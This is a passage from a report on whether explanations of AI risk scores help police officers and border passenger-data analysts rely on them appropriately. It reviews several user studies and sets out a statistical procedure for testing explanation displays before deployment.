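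For these leads, an explanation is more useful for ruling a lead out than for confirming it, because the analyst can check the premises but not the conclusion. The analyst can discover that the passenger did not pay cash, or that there was an innocent reason for booking late. But confirming the cash payment and the late booking does little to show that the passenger is smuggling.

The screening example gives an idea of how much this could achieve. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 wrong leads rest on a factual error that a record trail exposes, and that none of the 80 right leads does. Analysts who find every error are left with 780 leads, and precision rises from 7.4% to:

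80 / (80 + 700) ≈ 10.3%

That spares 300 innocent people further attention, which is well worth doing. But the other 700 wrong leads have true explanations, and the analyst needs information from outside the tool to recognise that these leads are wrong.

Uncertain outcomes also make it harder to define good reliance. Suppose two passengers have identical bookings and the software scores both at 30. An analyst refers both, and officers find cocaine on one and nothing on the other. By the usual definition, the analyst relied on the tool appropriately in the first case and too much in the second, despite having the same information about both. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer to grade the strategy, counting reliance as appropriate when the tool is expected to outperform the person, given what is known at the time.

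This is fairer to the analyst, but the agency still has to find out how often a reasonable sample of the tool's leads proves right, so that it knows what to expect from the tool. It can do this even if it never learns the truth about most leads. The right strategy also depends on what the agency would do about the lead. A 7.4% chance of finding a trafficker may easily justify five minutes reading a booking, but ninety minutes of questioning and a luggage search need a much better reason.

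## How police officers and analysts have used explanations

Police officers usually have a professional view of a case before they see the software's suggestion, unlike most participants in the experiments with mazes, flats and reviews. The few studies with police users suggest that this view affects their response to a tool more than an explanation does. None of these studies shows whether explanations led officers to make more correct decisions in real cases.

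### Advice that matches the officer's own view

In the largest experiment, run in the spring of 2021, contacts in four Dutch police departments forwarded an online survey from Selten and colleagues to about 400 officers. Of these, 124 completed at least one of three scenarios: a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. The officers had to help seal off the area around the crime. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations.

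The researchers first asked officers which location they would expect to be right. Cash-machine robbers, for example, almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so the location near the motorway matched the officers' professional judgement and the other contradicted it. Each participant received one of the two recommendations at random, with or without a short reason. The reason given for the less obvious location was that it would stop the suspects from fleeing into the neighbouring town.

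Officers rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. The 294 completed scenarios gave these averages:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice contradicts professional judgement** | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| **Advice matches professional judgement** | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted matching advice significantly more (p = 0.003). Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40). A small effect is therefore possible, but one of more than about half a point is unlikely. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, although this link was only just significant (p = 0.045).

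Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias and less prone to automation bias than people in other automated fields. The first part of this conclusion goes a little further than the data, because it can be reasonable to trust advice more when it agrees with one's own judgement. Suppose an officer and a tool each pick the better of two locations 70% of the time, independently of each other. When they agree, they are right in about 84% of cases:

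0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

When they disagree, each is right half the time. An officer who trusted both recommendations equally would be ignoring useful information. An experiment shows bias only if officers discount contradictory advice more than its accuracy justifies. This experiment couldn't show that, because neither location was the correct answer and the researchers measured trust rather than accuracy.

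The evidence against automation bias is also limited. Officers rated their trust in unexplained advice that contradicted their judgement at 4.73 on average, above the midpoint of the scale. They trusted it less than advice that matched their judgement, but did not dismiss it.

The groups also differed in their general trust in technology. Among officers who saw no explanation, those who received matching advice scored just under 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who received contradictory advice. Selten and colleagues doubt that this imbalance affected the findings much, and suggest that the advice itself may have caused it. The gap in trust in the recommendation was about as large, at 0.53 points, but only 0.27 points among officers who saw an explanation.

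The finding about explanations applies to short, everyday ones that the researchers wrote by hand. These were contrastive, meaning that they gave a reason for choosing one location over the other. Officers rated the explained advice as more detailed, but an officer reading that suspects "often flee via the highway" learns nothing new and has nothing to check. A count of past escapes from the same spot might have had more influence.

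If officers follow a tool only when it agrees with them, the tool has no effect on their decisions. An officer choosing between two locations would go to the same one with or without the tool, but would be more confident in the choice with it.

### Retired officers and patrol hotspots

In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) used a task that did have correct answers. They recruited 12 Dutch officers who had retired within the previous five years, mostly from senior posts, because serving officers were hesitant to take part amid the debate about the AI Act. In a second study, they gave the same task to 180 online workers with no police experience.

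Participants decided which of several hotspots on a map should get a police patrol. In each of eight rounds they read notes, supposedly from their own diary and from police intelligence, and picked a hotspot. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. One group saw no explanation for the assistant's choice, while the other groups saw a text explanation, a visual one or both.

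The retired officers who saw text and visuals together reported the most trust, at 61 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 41 for the other groups combined. With about three officers in each group, the difference could easily reflect who happened to be in each one, and the researchers report no statistical test of it. Among the online workers, reported trust did not depend on the explanation (p = 0.479), though they rated the visual and combined formats as more useful than no explanation.

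No explanation format improved decisions in either study. On average, the retired officers chose the correct hotspot in four of the eight rounds and the online workers in three.

These scores are of limited value because the study's designers decided which hotspots were correct. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could prove a hotspot correct in real life without complete information about every area. The designers made the assistant right in four rounds and the notes right in five, so copying the assistant every time would have matched the retired officers' average, and following the notes every time would have beaten it.

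The study's design also gave explanations little chance to help. The researchers classed the assistant as more or less trustworthy in each round, depending on the location data available to it, but its advice was right in two of the four rounds in each category. So even a perfect explanation of how good its data was could not have helped anyone spot the wrong advice. The hospital study with 19 doctors had a similar problem, since its explanations were identical for safe and unsafe doses.

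The participants' comments are more useful than their scores. Half of the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation. One appreciated learning from the assistant's explanation that there was a military unit in the area, because a patrol there would need to be a joint operation.

Others objected to the tool itself. The officer who trusted such systems least at the start, rating them 2 out of 10, wrote that using AI in predictive policing was "fundamentally wrong". Explaining a single hotspot does not address that objection, and an officer who holds it may reject the tool's advice whether or not it is good.

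Twelve of the online workers described the opposite reaction. When an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much effort. The same happened in the maze experiments when routes were written out in words. These participants were not police officers, but an officer with a long queue has at least as good a reason to do the same.

### What crime-linkage analysts checked

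The most realistic study took place at Britain's National Crime Agency, where Woodhams and colleagues watched analysts use LATIS, the tool that ranks sexual offences by how likely they are to share an offender. Six analysts from the agency's specialist unit volunteered, three of them senior. They worked on real crime series they did not already know, in 16 sessions that typically lasted 75 to 120 minutes. Each list of 20 offences included at least one linked to the starting case, but neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this.

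Eye tracking showed that the analysts looked most often at the case reference number, which they needed to find the offence in other databases. They looked next most often at the columns for distance and similarity of method. Further down the list, they stopped looking at the probabilities but still examined those two columns.

Woodhams and colleagues take this as a sign that the display supports the way analysts verify links. But the features in the two columns, which contribute most to the score, are also the ones analysts already know best from their work. Eye tracking can't show whether analysts are learning from the explanation or looking for the evidence they have always looked for. One analyst asked for a way to remove features that seemed irrelevant to a case. This would make the screen easier to read, but it would also let analysts hide features that didn't fit a hunch.

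The clearest evidence of checking is analysts' use of the behavioural matrix, the chart of recorded behaviours that does not depend on the model's predictions. They opened it 279 times, and at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions, nearly always to compare a single offence with the starting case.

Woodhams and colleagues report that the average opening was 34% shorter in the second session than in the first, and 37% shorter in the third. They attribute this partly to a simpler starting case and partly to growing familiarity with the tool. Changes in each analyst's total time were less consistent.

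| Analyst | Session 1: minutes open (times opened) | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 (10) | 16.6 (24) | 21.3 (29) |
| 2 | 8.4 (19) | 7.4 (22) | 3.7 (20) |
| 3 | 78.0 (29) | 59.7 (22) | 89.2 (22) |
| 4 | 46.8 (4) | 0.3 (1) | 0.2 (1) |
| 5 | 6.7 (9) | 8.4 (11) | did not take part |
| 6 | 128.6 (38) | 71.6 (18) | did not take part |

Analyst 1 used the matrix more each time, while analyst 4 almost stopped using it after the first session. The average for the third session is lower partly because analyst 6, who tended to keep the matrix open for a long time, was absent. Six people are too few to show whether analysts generally check less as they get used to a tool, but an individual's habits can change within three sessions, as analyst 4's did.

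There may be a harmless reason for this, since analysts also consulted other databases that the researchers could not track. The time an analyst had the matrix open also doesn't show how long they spent reading it. Analyst 6 had it open for more than two hours in one session, presumably while doing other things.

The setting probably encouraged careful work. The analysts had volunteered, two researchers sat with them taking notes, and the eye tracker required a chin rest. They might open the matrix less often during routine work, when nobody is watching.

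The published results cover usability and attention, not how many linked offences the analysts found. The study also had no comparison group working without the coloured cells that explain each score. It therefore shows that experienced analysts check what a prediction is based on when they have the time and a good way to do it, but not that the explanations improved their conclusions. The best evidence that participants read critically is that they noticed the wrong data in the radar plot.

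In surveys after each session, analysts said the tool was easy to use but disagreed about how useful it was. Their ratings rose from one session to the next although the tool had not changed, so familiarity alone may have improved their opinion of it.

### Explanations in the wrong vocabulary

Beer and colleagues built a prototype that explains burglary forecasts and tried it with four analysts at three German police units. The analysts first showed a researcher how they handled the weekly predictions. A few weeks later, each explored the prototype for about an hour, with no set task. The researchers used interviews and observation rather than measurements because there were so few participants.

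The analysts liked having information they could not see before, such as the number of crimes behind a forecast. Two said the tool helped them understand the model better, especially which factors it used. A third could not connect what the tool showed with their own idea of how the forecasts were made.

They had most trouble with what they called scientific language. One analyst said it would make sense to be told, for example, that burglars have little interest in a neighbourhood because its residents have low purchasing power and can't afford watches.

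A supplier could easily produce explanations like the analyst's example, particularly with a language model, but they might not be true. The prototype relied mainly on statistics about earlier offences, so an explanation about residents who own no watches could sound plausible without reflecting how the prototype made its prediction. If analysts need reasons of that kind, the developer has to build a model that uses such facts, or at least show them separately as background information.

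Some analysts also struggled with the counterfactuals, even when they understood the words. This may be partly because the substitute model imitated the real one imperfectly, as Beer and colleagues acknowledge. Analysts couldn't understand the menu question about which group of features predicted the result with the greatest certainty. One analyst wanted to know why the software had left an area out of the forecast. Explanations attached only to leads don't cover such omissions, although a missed area may matter just as much.

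The prototype also changed who had to deal with uncertainty. Normally the forecasting team deals with the uncertainty in the data and passes on only the result, which makes the next person's job simpler. The explanations showed the local analysts that uncertainty, and they then had to decide how to interpret it. Three of the four analysts said they would still need to contact the forecasting team when they had trouble understanding something. An agency that introduces explanations should therefore also decide who is responsible for resolving the doubts they raise.

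Dutch police employees who use a program that classifies text had similar priorities. According to *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues, 2024), they cared a great deal about the usability and usefulness of an explanation, and less about its interpretability and understandability. These priorities do not quite match the AI Act's requirement that users be able to interpret the output. An explanation might meet that requirement and still go unread because it does not help anyone finish the task.

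The British investigators interviewed by Nowack and colleagues also linked explanations to practical needs. One would accept a slower tool if it were more accurate, and defined accuracy as understanding context the way a person does. Another wanted a short report with a few key elements to review later. The investigators expected people to validate the results, and one was willing to record why they had changed an output.

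The same investigators said the volume of cases was enormous and wanted less manual work, partly because the material can be distressing. This conflicts with their wish for human validation. If an investigator has to open every original file to check the tool's answer, the tool saves little time and the investigator still sees the distressing material. Explanations that point to a few passages would reduce the conflict, if those passages are the ones that matter.

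Colleagues can also explain a tool to its users. Beer and colleagues summarise research at the Dutch police by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2021), who studied intelligence officers acting as "knowledge brokers" between the data scientists and the users of a predictive system. The officers were supposed to make the system's opaque predictions understandable, but they eventually replaced them with their own.

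This can be an improvement if the intelligence officers' judgement about the area is more accurate than the model's predictions. But a patrol officer who receives such a forecast may think it comes from the software, and an evaluation of the software would then unknowingly measure the intelligence officers' judgement. It is also an extreme case of selective use, because the forecast keeps the tool's authority even though officers have replaced its predictions.

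### Why citizens responded differently

Explanations had a clear effect on members of the public who used a police recommender. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested a mock version of a system that helps people report crime to the Dutch police. According to an earlier conference abstract, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), participants filed a report of online fraud, received a recommendation and decided whether to submit an official one.

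In Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues' first experiment, 717 people saw either no explanation, an explanation of the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Every kind of explanation raised their trust and made them more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told people specifically how to get the result they wanted. The researchers conclude that any form of explanation strengthens trust, perhaps because people see that the government has made an effort to explain itself.

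If that interpretation is correct, the effect may help public relations, but it is worrying for oversight. People who respond to the presence of an explanation, regardless of its content, would trust a wrong recommendation as readily as a correct one. The experiment could not test this because every participant received the same recommendation.

The two sets of results do not quite establish that explanations persuade citizens but not police officers. A significant effect in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ. The first citizen experiment had almost six times as many participants as the one with officers, so it could detect smaller effects, and the tasks were different.

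Still, there is good reason to expect police officers and fraud victims to respond differently to explanations. Officers have seen or trained for many escapes and know where they would go without any software. Most fraud victims have little idea whether their case is a matter for the police, so they have no strong view for the recommendation to contradict. If this is right, explanations mainly persuade people who know little about the matter themselves, and new recruits would be easier to persuade than experienced officers. Two of the German analysts said the burglary prototype could help newcomers, who might also be the people it persuades most easily.

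### When an explanation might help

In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer propose a model in which an explanation is one of several influences on whether an officer relies appropriately on a recommendation, alongside features of the person, the task and the organisation. A well-designed explanation supports appropriate reliance, ideally by giving the officer considerations for deciding whether to follow, reject or cross-check the recommendation. Two of the three authors also worked on the Dutch escape-route experiment, in which explanations had no significant effect on trust.

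The model fits the police studies reasonably well. The crime-linkage analysts had expertise, time and independent evidence one click away, and they cross-checked extensively. The officers in the escape-route experiment had expertise but no evidence to consult, so they could compare the advice only with their own judgement. The online workers in the hotspot study had neither expertise nor an easy way to check the answer, and some simply accepted it.

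This is partly hindsight, because a model that lets many features of a situation affect the result in either direction can account for almost any result once it is known. The model is more useful if an agency uses it to make predictions before a trial, for example that analysts with five minutes per lead will cross-check more than those with one. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* presents the model as a way to identify which characteristics matter in a particular organisation, which is probably its best use.

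It also suggests that an agency whose analysts rely too much on machine-suggested leads should not start by redesigning the explanation. If analysts approve leads because they need a supervisor's signature to drop one, a clearer counterfactual explanation will make little difference.

### Why selective use may not last

Police users in these studies were selective and sometimes stubborn, and showed few signs of blind acceptance. They compared advice with their own judgement, looked at the features they already believed in and, in the Dutch case, substituted their own predictions. These findings weaken the common fear that officers will do whatever the software recommends.

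Selten and colleagues point out that officers will not correct a tool's mistakes when these match their own biases. This is likely to happen often, because many tools learn from records of past police work. If officers have long stopped too many young men from one district, the model may learn to flag young men from that district, and the officer who reviews the flag may find it obviously sensible. The officer's experience is then a poor safeguard against discrimination by the tool.

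The studies were also short, and only one of them compared explained with unexplained advice in a reasonably large group of police officers.

| Study | Police users | Contact with the tool | Known correct answer? | Comparison without explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | 124 officers | Up to three online scenarios | No | Yes |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 12 retired officers | Eight rounds after a trial round | Yes, set by the designers | Yes, about three people |
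| Beer and colleagues | 4 analysts | About an hour | No | No |
| Woodhams and colleagues | 6 analysts | Two or three sessions | At least one known link per list, but no published accuracy | No |

Someone who has used a tool for an hour has no track record to rely on, so they fall back on their own judgement. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, and they call for research on repeated use. Aviation is the usual example. One of the British investigators said he would need to use a tool himself before he had faith in it, which implies that his scepticism would fade if the tool did well.

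What people learn from long use depends on how often the tool is right. An analyst who checks 50 leads a day from a tool that is right 99% of the time will find, on average, only one mistake every two days. The analyst may sensibly conclude that checking isn't worth the effort, and will then miss the mistakes. A database match that is nearly always correct could have this effect.

Analysts would learn the opposite from the traveller score with a precision of 7.4%, because dismissing every lead from it would be right about 93% of the time. After a few months of leads that mostly point to innocent passengers, an analyst may stop reading the explanations and miss the rare correct lead. Long use could therefore lead the same person to over-rely on one tool and under-rely on another.

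Learning either lesson requires feedback, which passenger units seldom get. An analyst who never hears what happened to a lead has to judge the tool by other signs, such as whether its reasons sound professional and whether colleagues trust it. Explanations could then influence analysts more than they did in the experiments, and for worse reasons.

Workload is the other major difference. The crime-linkage analysts had between 75 and 120 minutes for a list of 20 offences, or roughly four to six minutes for each. An analyst with 400 flags in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. In every session, analysts 3 and 6 kept the behavioural matrix open for longer than 72 seconds on average. An analyst with so little time can't check every lead and has to use a rule of thumb, such as accepting leads, rejecting them or going by the score. None of the studies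 shows which rule police analysts choose.

Police experts agree more about these risks than about how to respond to them. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025), a review led by Maximilian Zocholl of Europol, the EU's police agency, warns that people may rely blindly on an output simply because it comes with an explanation. It also argues that police forces run larger risks by not using explanations than by exploring and developing them. That judgement is reasonable for models that nobody can otherwise inspect. It is much less certain for a display that adds a persuasive paragraph to a score, and the police studies are too small to settle the question.

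Better evidence may come slowly. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, reports that forces are rapidly adopting AI investigation tools. Most of the forces' internal evaluations suggest improved productivity, but the College sees a need to evaluate impact more robustly. A force can process more files per day and still make worse decisions about them. The College also lists a master's project at Brunel University, due for completion in September 2026, that tests human decisions in AI-assisted counter-terrorism analysis with realistic scenarios.

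### No evidence from border analysts

None of these studies lists border guards, customs officers or passenger-data analysts among its participants. The experiments with citizens concern fraud reports, and those with police concern escape routes, patrols, burglaries and linked sexual offences. They therefore provide no direct evidence of how an explanation affects someone deciding whether a traveller should undergo further checks.

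Review figures show that German passenger-data analysts drop more than half of the cases that the software opens. The figures cannot establish how analysts use explanations, because nearly all of those cases are database matches and the figures do not show what the analysts saw on their screens.

The police results may not apply well to border analysts. Patrol officers have their own views about where robbers flee, but an analyst usually knows nothing about a passenger before the flag appears, and has no professional intuition about whether that passenger is carrying drugs. The analyst therefore resembles the citizens with fraud reports, who had little basis for questioning the recommendation and trusted it more when it came with any kind of explanation.

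Border analysts have views about routes, nationalities and ways of paying. If they rely on those views instead of knowledge about the passenger, an explanation that mentions a familiar route may persuade them because it fits a stereotype. This would be both confirmation bias and over-reliance, and it would most affect passengers from countries the analysts already regard with suspicion. Alternatively, experienced analysts may have seen so many innocent travellers on those routes that they discount the pattern.

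## Testing explanations with analysts before deployment

Published studies do not settle whether explanations improve police or border decisions, so an agency has to test a display on its own analysts to find out whether it helps them. The analysts work through past cases whose outcomes the agency knows, some with the explanation and some without, and the agency counts how often they follow right and wrong leads. The hardest parts are choosing the cases and interpreting the counts.

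### The procedure

1. Collect past cases with known outcomes. Leave out any that the tool learned from or that the participating analysts handled, and remove everything added to the file after the date of the lead.
2. Run the current tool on these cases. Draw right and wrong leads at random from its output, and add some records that it did not flag.
3. Show the analyst each record without the tool's output and ask for a first judgement: pursue or drop.
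4. Show the tool's output. Let chance decide whether the explanation comes with it.
5. Ask for a final judgement.
6. Log the time taken and every record, link and explanation that the analyst opened.

The wrong leads should be the tool's real mistakes, because errors that a tester invents may be much easier to spot. Each lead also needs the explanation that the tool generates for it, after the developer has checked that explanation against the model. Including unflagged records keeps the analysts' first judgement independent of the tool. If every record in the test were flagged, as in daily work, analysts would know the tool's answer before they began.

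Each analyst should see about half the cases with an explanation, and each case should appear with its explanation for about half the analysts. Otherwise, the cases with explanations may differ in difficulty from those without, or may be judged by more lenient analysts. The order of cases should also vary between analysts. In the crime-linkage study, all six analysts took the series in the same order, so Woodhams and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of growing familiarity from that of easier cases.

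Experiments now routinely record people's first judgement before showing them the tool's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this step in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that people may cling to their first answer and that many real decisions include no such step. An agency can find out how much the step affects its analysts' decisions by showing some of them the tool's output straight away.

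A separate group can instead judge the cases without the tool. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often advice changed a decision by comparing such a group's decisions on each case with those of people who received advice. This method avoids the anchoring problem but cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

A temporary logging function in the software may be enough, as in the crime-linkage study, although it will miss searches in other databases. The log should record views of explanations separately from views of the underlying records, because an analyst who opens only the explanation may not be checking the lead at all. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the explanations more reported relying more on the AI, while those who used the evidence more reported relying on it less.

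### What each measure misses

Suppose analysts review 100 right and 100 wrong leads with an explanation, and the same number without one. Before seeing the tool's output, they would pursue 50 of the right leads and 20 of the wrong ones in each condition. After seeing it, they pursue 60 right and 30 wrong leads without an explanation, and 80 right and 45 wrong leads with one. Assume also that no analyst abandons a judgement that the tool confirms.

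| Measure | Calculation | No explanation | Explanation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong leads pursued ÷ all wrong leads | 30% | 45% | Whether the analyst would have made the same mistake alone |
| Under-reliance rate | Right leads dropped ÷ all right leads | 40% | 20% | Whether the analyst recognises right leads or simply pursues more of everything |
| Switch rate | Changes to the tool's answer ÷ first judgements that differed from it | 15% | 42% | Whether the tool was right |
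| Agreement | Leads pursued ÷ all leads | 45% | 62.5% | Whether the tool was right, and whether it had any influence |
| Accuracy | Right leads pursued and wrong leads dropped ÷ all leads | 65% | 67.5% | Opposite changes that cancel out |

Accuracy is the most common of these measures, used in 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It barely changes here because two shifts in reliance offset each other, as in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022).

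Self-reported trust is easy to collect but a poor substitute for any of these figures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, how much people said they relied on the AI had a correlation of only 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation. Neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the advice.

Mehrotra and colleagues used four measures of behaviour in their study of patrol hotspots. Two were the switch rate and agreement. The third was the number of decisions that showed appropriate reliance. The fourth was whether participants knew who was better informed, themselves or the assistant, and relied on that party. Participants ticked a box if they thought the assistant was better at the task than they were.

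The last two measures can contradict each other. In one round the assistant had better data than the participant but was wrong, so relying on it was appropriate by one measure and inappropriate by the other. An agency that judges reliance by who was better informed has to know how reliable the tool and the analyst each are on that type of case. Mehrotra and colleagues could set this themselves because their scenarios were invented.

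Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that isolate the tool's influence. As Raees and Papangelis explain, both use only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the tool's:

Relative AI reliance = changes to the tool's right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the tool right

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the tool wrong

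In the invented test, the explanation raises relative AI reliance from 10 of 50 cases (20%) to 30 of 50 (60%), but lowers relative self-reliance from 70 of 80 (88%) to 55 of 80 (69%). If an agency reported only the first change, the explanation would look like a success. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. Example-based explanations increased relative AI reliance compared with feature-based ones, but reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

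The two measures have a serious gap for police work. In the invented test, analysts would have pursued 20 of the wrong leads anyway, and both calculations exclude these leads because the tool only confirmed the analysts' view. If an officer and a tool share a bias, the results leave out the mistakes they both make. The agency should therefore also report the ordinary over-reliance rate.

### Reweighting the result

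Half the leads in the invented test are right, which makes measurement easier. But the traveller-screening example used throughout this report had 80 right leads and 1,000 wrong ones, and applying the same rates to that mix gives a very different result.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right leads pursued, of 80** | 48 | 64 |
| **Wrong leads pursued, of 1,000** | 300 | 450 |
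| **Accuracy** | 748 of 1,080 (69%) | 614 of 1,080 (57%) |
| **Precision of the leads pursued** | 13.8% | 12.5% |

The explanation leads analysts to pursue 16 more right leads and 150 more wrong ones. Accuracy falls by 12 percentage points, although it rose by 2.5 in the test. If p is the share of leads that are right, the explanation improves accuracy only when:

20 × p > 15 × (1 − p), or p > 43%

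A test result therefore means little until the agency reweights it to match the real share of right leads. Even then, accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between the displays, because dropping every lead would score higher than either. It is more useful to know that each extra right lead comes with about nine extra wrong ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people named in the wrong leads.

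The explanation in this example is not worthless. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they want before they say yes. With H as the share of right leads pursued, F as the share of wrong leads pursued, and z as the conversion of a share into standard deviations on a normal curve:

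Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The explanation raises sensitivity slightly, from 0.78 to 0.97, but with only 100 leads of each kind, this difference could easily be chance. The criterion falls much further, from 0.14 to −0.36, which means analysts are far readier to pursue a lead. If the gain in sensitivity is real and analysts had still pursued only 30% of wrong leads, they would have pursued about 67% of right ones, up from 60%. On the screening figures, that is five or six more right leads and no more wrong ones. So before discarding the explanation, the agency could tell analysts to require more evidence before pursuing a lead, then test it again.

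### How many analysts and cases

Explanations often have small effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding them raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People were no better at overriding wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). A test that can detect only changes of 15 points or more would probably miss effects this small.

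A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed for each display:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates being compared. The value 1.96 limits the risk of detecting a difference when there is none to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise in the acceptance of wrong leads from 30% to 45%, the agency needs about 160 decisions on wrong leads for each display. To detect a rise from 30% to 35%, it needs about 1,370 for each display.

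An agency learns less from 20 decisions by one analyst than from one decision by each of 20 analysts, because some people accept more leads than others. A test that compares two displays using separate groups of analysts therefore needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions as it would if every decision were independent, where m is the number of wrong leads each analyst sees and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With 20 wrong leads each and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.9 times as many. If every analyst sees both displays instead, the differences between lenient and strict analysts largely cancel out.

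| Rise in acceptance of wrong leads | Analysts needed in total, one display each | Analysts needed if everyone sees both displays |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 45% | 48 | 15 |
| 30% to 35% | 400 | 124 |

The smaller numbers depend on the assumptions that the explanation affects everyone about equally and that seeing it on one case does not change how people judge the next. The second assumption is doubtful if analysts learn from explanations how the tool works. Adding analysts can't make up for too few cases. If all 124 people judge the same 20 wrong leads, the result may depend on a few unusual ones.

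Time is another limit. With 20 wrong leads, 20 right ones and 10 unflagged records at five minutes each, every analyst needs more than four hours. *Argus* (2020) presents a tool for planning experiments and discusses the risks of fatigue, learning and effects carried over from one condition to the next. It uses simulation to show what an experimenter gains or loses by changing the number of participants or the design.

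Published experiments have similar total sample sizes. Mehrotra and colleagues calculated that they needed about 179 people to compare four groups, assuming a default effect size much larger than the differences in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) planned for about 500 people in each group to detect differences of five points, with stricter requirements than those used here. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had 309 participants on average, but 20 of the 22 used novices, who are much easier to recruit than intelligence analysts.

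A planned British study of counter-terrorism analysis aims to recruit at least 120 professionals, or about 24 for each of five conditions (College of Policing, *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, 2026). All participants will judge the same ambiguous case, which has five suspicious indicators, each balanced by a possible innocent explanation. If each person makes one yes-or-no decision, comparing groups of 24 would reliably detect only a very large shift, such as from 30% to about 68% answering yes. The case has no known correct answer, so the study can test whether a risk score changes people's judgements, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

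### What a small unit can do

A unit with six analysts cannot measure a five-point difference, so it should not treat a non-significant result as proof that the explanation is harmless. It can still estimate how often its staff catch mistakes overall. Suppose the six analysts each review ten wrong leads and accept 18 of the 60 in total. The best estimate of their error rate on wrong leads is 30%, with a plausible range from about 14% to 46% after allowing for differences between analysts. This range is too wide to choose between two displays, but it is enough to reject a supplier's claim that users catch nine out of ten errors.

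Small trials are also good for finding faults that would not show up in any statistic, such as the wrong data in the crime-linkage tool's radar plot. A unit can sit with its analysts, ask them afterwards why they dropped or pursued each lead, and look for wrong leads that nearly everyone accepted. For example, a trial might show that five out of six analysts accepted the same false match because the display hid the booking date, which the developer could then fix.

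Units that use the same tool can pool their results. Fifteen analysts from three agencies could run the smaller version of the test in the table if they all use the same cases and display. Sharing real files across borders may be unlawful, so the agencies might have to agree on realistic invented files, which are less convincing.

### What distorts the results

Cases with known outcomes are a biased sample, because a passenger unit mostly learns the truth about leads that an earlier analyst forwarded. That analyst has already dropped the most obvious mistakes, so the remaining wrong leads are harder to spot than those in the daily queue, and the test will probably overstate how often analysts accept wrong leads. If the law allows it, the unit could check a random sample of dropped cases for later arrests, though a passenger with no later arrest may still have carried contraband.

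Crime linkage has a similar problem, because convictions can confirm that two offences belong to the same series, but an offence with no confirmed link may also be part of it. An analyst who correctly pursues that offence could therefore be marked wrong.

Police action can also create the outcome that seems to confirm a lead. If a forecast sends more patrols to a neighbourhood, officers will record offences there that they would otherwise have missed, and both the forecast and the commander who followed it will look right. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research on feedback loops that keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the actual crime rate. Police protection can have the opposite effect, as with the risk levels from Spain's VioGén, because preventing the predicted violence can make a sound assessment look wrong. A test should use outcomes that depend as little as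 possible on where officers were looking, such as burglaries reported by residents instead of drugs found in searches.

Reweighting adjusts the results for rare targets, but it assumes that analysts would behave the same way if most leads were wrong. They may not, since they learn from experience how often to expect a right lead. A test with the real mix throughout would need about 1,350 leads to include 100 right ones. It is more practical to measure the rates on a balanced set, then give a few analysts a long session with the real mix and see whether their rates differ.

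People also take more care when they know someone is watching. The agency can reduce this effect by placing test cases in the ordinary queue, after telling staff that it will do this but not which cases are tests. It must then intercept every test case before it leaves the unit, or officers could stop a real traveller because of a test.

Incentives also affect test results. Mehrotra and colleagues awarded 10 points for a correct hotspot and deducted 10 for a wrong one, but an analyst at work may fear missing a terrorist far more than troubling an innocent passenger. If the test penalises both mistakes equally, analysts may drop leads they would pass on at work.

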